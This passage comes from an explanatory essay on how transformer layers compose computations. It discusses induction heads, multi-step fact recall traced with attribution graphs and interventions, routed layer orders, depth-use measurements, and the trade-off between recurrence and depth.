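The match is at position 2, so the induction head copies "seven" from there and raises its score as the next token. If the two heads ran in the opposite order, the third column would still be empty when the induction head read it. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. The heads also worked on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow one another could not help.

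To measure how much paths of each length contribute, Elhage and colleagues then ran a two-layer model repeatedly with the proportions frozen, each time letting information pass through one more head on its way to the output. Paths through two heads made little difference to the model's error. The induction heads do depend on the first layer, but through the proportions that the test held fixed. The test alone would therefore make the model look like an ensemble of paths through at most one head each, with no use for a sequence of layers.

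Induction heads also help to explain why swapping neighbouring layers does so little harm. The first head has to run before the second, but the two need not be close. If they are in layers 5 and 12 of a large model, no single swap of neighbouring layers can reverse their order, but reversing the whole middle of the network would.

These were toy models without feed-forward blocks, and most heads in the two-layer model did not seem to combine in this way. Elhage and colleagues later corrected their original diagram of these interactions, which a software bug had affected. They report that large models also form many induction heads, built in the same way.

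### A fact recalled in two steps

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked for a sequence of steps in a full-sized model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model could be using a stored direct link between the two cities, or it could be first working out that Dallas is in Texas.

The researchers drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which internal features contribute to which others on a single prompt. The features come from a separately trained model, and each stands for a recognisable idea such as Texas or state capitals. The graph showed a Texas feature between Dallas and Austin, as well as a more direct path. The researchers then replaced Texas with California inside the language model, and, as *MicroLens* (2026) recounts, the answer became "Sacramento". A direct link from Dallas to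 Austin could not produce that answer, so some later step must take whichever US state it receives and supply its capital.

*ADAG* (2026) reports that manual tracing found very similar steps in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, which also retrieves the state first and then its capital. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced 50 such questions in that model through individual neurons. In the Dallas example, the neurons that promote naming a capital lie in layers 17 to 23, and those that specifically promote "Austin" lie in the last two layers. Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research, reports that several groups have rebuilt the attribution-graph method and reproduced many of the original findings.

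*MicroLens* repeated the exchange of states in Gemma-3-4B, a model with 34 layers. At the word "Dallas", one method could read "Texas" from the running vector as early as layer 7, though a simpler method could read it only from layer 22. Replacing Texas with California at that word again produced the answer "Sacramento". At another position in the prompt, Texas was just as readable, but replacing it left the answer at "Austin". A fact can therefore be present in a layer without any later layer using it. The model's mistakes also fit a sequence of two steps, because in most of them it completes only the first. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Tampa, it answers "Florida".

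Smaller models may use a shorter route. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B and found a head in layer 18 that copies "Austin" from the position of "Dallas" to the end of the prompt. A stored association between the two cities might be enough for the head to do this. This route still has an order, because the feed-forward block in layer 17 first adds a feature that makes the head select places associated with Dallas.

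*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that the graphs only approximate the model and that researchers prune them heavily to make them readable. The original graphs also took the attention proportions as given, so they could miss a dependence like the one in an induction head. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added a way to explain those proportions. Replacing Texas with California is stronger evidence than any graph, because it changes the model itself and the answer changes to match.

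Supporters of either picture can cite such cases. The route from Dallas through Texas to Austin is one of very many paths, and its steps have to occur in order. It is also a small example of later layers building on earlier ones. But it fixes the order of only a few operations, so the network could still tolerate a good deal of reordering.

### Choosing the order to choose the strategy

If different computations need different orders, a network might do better by choosing its own order. Rahmani and colleagues built a transformer that does this, the Library of Layers. Its first and last four layers run in a fixed order. Between them, a small router picks one layer at a time from a shared library, 16 times in a row, so it can repeat some layers and leave out others. It chooses separately for each stretch of text, using only what came before.

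Rahmani and colleagues trained one such model, with 360 million weights, to solve sudoku puzzles by five different strategies, and another to solve mazes by five search methods. Only the router received a label naming the strategy. For each strategy, they extracted a typical route by taking the layer with the highest average probability at each step. They then replaced the label with a neutral filler, gave the model new puzzles, and forced it to follow one of the five routes.

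When forced onto a route, the model used that route's strategy close to 100% of the time, compared with 20% if it picked one at random. In sudoku, every step had to be legal and follow the requested strategy's rules, and the solution had to be correct. The maze result, also nearly 100%, is stronger evidence in one respect, because all five maze methods produce the same kind of list of visited cells and differ only in the order of the visits. Sudoku strategies differ in how the model writes its steps, so a route might have controlled little more than the format.

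The route therefore determines the strategy, but it is less clear that the order of the layers does. Forcing a route also fixes which layers run, how often each runs and how strongly each contributes. Because only the router received the label, the route was the rest of the model's only source of information about the strategy. If one layer in the library only wrote "search depth-first" into the running vector, any route containing that layer would produce a depth-first search, almost wherever the layer ran. Running exactly the same layers with the same strengths in a shuffled order would separate the two explanations. Rahmani and colleagues do not report this control experiment, so their result is good evidence that the route controls the strategy but only suggestive evidence that the order does.

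A free choice of order also brought no large advantage on ordinary text. Rahmani and colleagues trained models with a billion weights on mathematical material and compared them at equal computation. The Library of Layers scored 0.4 to 2.0 points higher on all five benchmarks than a standard model with the same restricted attention pattern, but none of these differences is clearly larger than chance. Although no fixed order was imposed, training still gave most layers in the library a rough place in the sequence. These layers ran at neighbouring depths, while some others ran at many.

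### Do harder problems use more layers?

A deep model could in principle solve a long problem in steps, with later layers building on the results of earlier ones. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found few signs of this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. They concentrated on mathematics, where skipping and reordering layers do the most damage.

They ran their main model, Llama 3.1 70B, on ten word problems from GSM8K, skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the contributions of all later layers changed. Those contributions changed a lot when the skipped layer was in the first half of the network and little when it was in the second, though the effect on the predicted token was about as large in both cases. The late layers therefore matter to the prediction but mostly don't use one another's results. This is close to what the path picture predicts, and it agrees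 with the earlier finding that shuffling layers in Llama 2 does the least harm in the second half.

Late layers also had almost no influence on later tokens, except for a few at the very top. The architecture partly explains this. Attention in a given layer can only draw on what lower layers have written at earlier positions, so most layers cannot use a result that first appears near the top.

Csordás and colleagues then asked whether harder problems shift the work to later layers. If $e_l$ measures how strongly layer $l$ influences later computation, their *depth score* is the average layer number weighted by influence:

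$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

With three layers whose influences are 3, 2 and 1, the score is $10/6 = 1.67$. If the influences are 1, 2 and 3 instead, the score is 2.33. The researchers computed the score for questions that chain together different numbers of facts and for competition problems at different levels of difficulty, with 20 examples of each. The score did not rise with the number of facts or the difficulty.

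This result and the Dallas result can both be true, because a model can have a mechanism that recalls a state and then its capital without adding a third stage for a third fact. The depth score tests whether the sequence gets longer when the problem does, so it would not detect a fixed sequence of two steps. Csordás and colleagues also found pairs of layers in which the later one builds directly on the earlier one, sometimes across many layers and several tokens, as in an induction head. They describe the result in their single two-fact example as less clear than in arithmetic.

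There are two other reasons to interpret the flat score cautiously. A model that cannot solve the harder questions would show no extra depth on them. Solutions to competition problems also usually spell out their steps, so each new token may require little further computation, even when the whole problem is hard.

In a second experiment, Csordás and colleagues compared two models of different depth, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 14B. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they fitted a linear map that predicts the larger model's running vector from the smaller one's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as those halfway through each model. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps. The match supports the first part of that claim, but the larger model could also do additional computation, because even the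 best-matching layers may differ in ways that no linear map predicts.

In smaller experiments from the same study, models trained from scratch on mathematical exercises all used more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger when training scored only the answers and not the questions, whose wording is unpredictable. Fine-tuning Llama on such exercises mostly failed to produce the effect. Language models' limited use of depth may therefore result from how people train them, not from a general property of layered networks.

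### Sequence in time instead of depth

Layers are also not the only place where steps can follow one another. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, studied networks that carry their final state over from one moment to the next and feed it back into the first layer. They kept the total computation per moment roughly constant and varied how to spend it, on more layers in sequence or on more and wider modules side by side:

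$$\text{work} \approx \text{layers} \times \text{modules per layer} \times \text{cost of one module}$$

One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. With the smallest budget, the best network with a carried-over state had four layers, while the best one without it had eight and still scored lower. Across three budgets, networks with a carried-over state gained nothing beyond two to four layers. Those without it kept benefiting from more layers, and with the largest budget they were still improving at 16. Small language models trained on about a billion tokens of web text showed the same pattern.

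A comparison of two Sokoban networks suggests that depth still matters despite this evidence. Anokhin and colleagues tested how much of the player's future route they could read from each network's internal state. The four-layer network had the more complete plan at first, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves, and the two then played almost equally well. The shallower network evidently did the missing steps later, so it still needed as many steps as the deeper one.

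A language model that writes out its reasoning has a similar way around its limited depth, because each written token goes back in at the first layer. Tracking a state through a long series of changes is an especially clear case of the choice between time and depth. If a ball starts under the first of three cups, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 leaves it under the third, while the same swaps in the opposite order leave it under the second. Anokhin and colleagues cite earlier work on hard versions of this problem, in which a single recurrent layer succeeded at every length tested, while transformers needed more layers to stay accurate. Time can replace depth only if the problem extends over several moments. If every moment brings a new problem that needs an immediate answer, all the steps have to fit into the layers.
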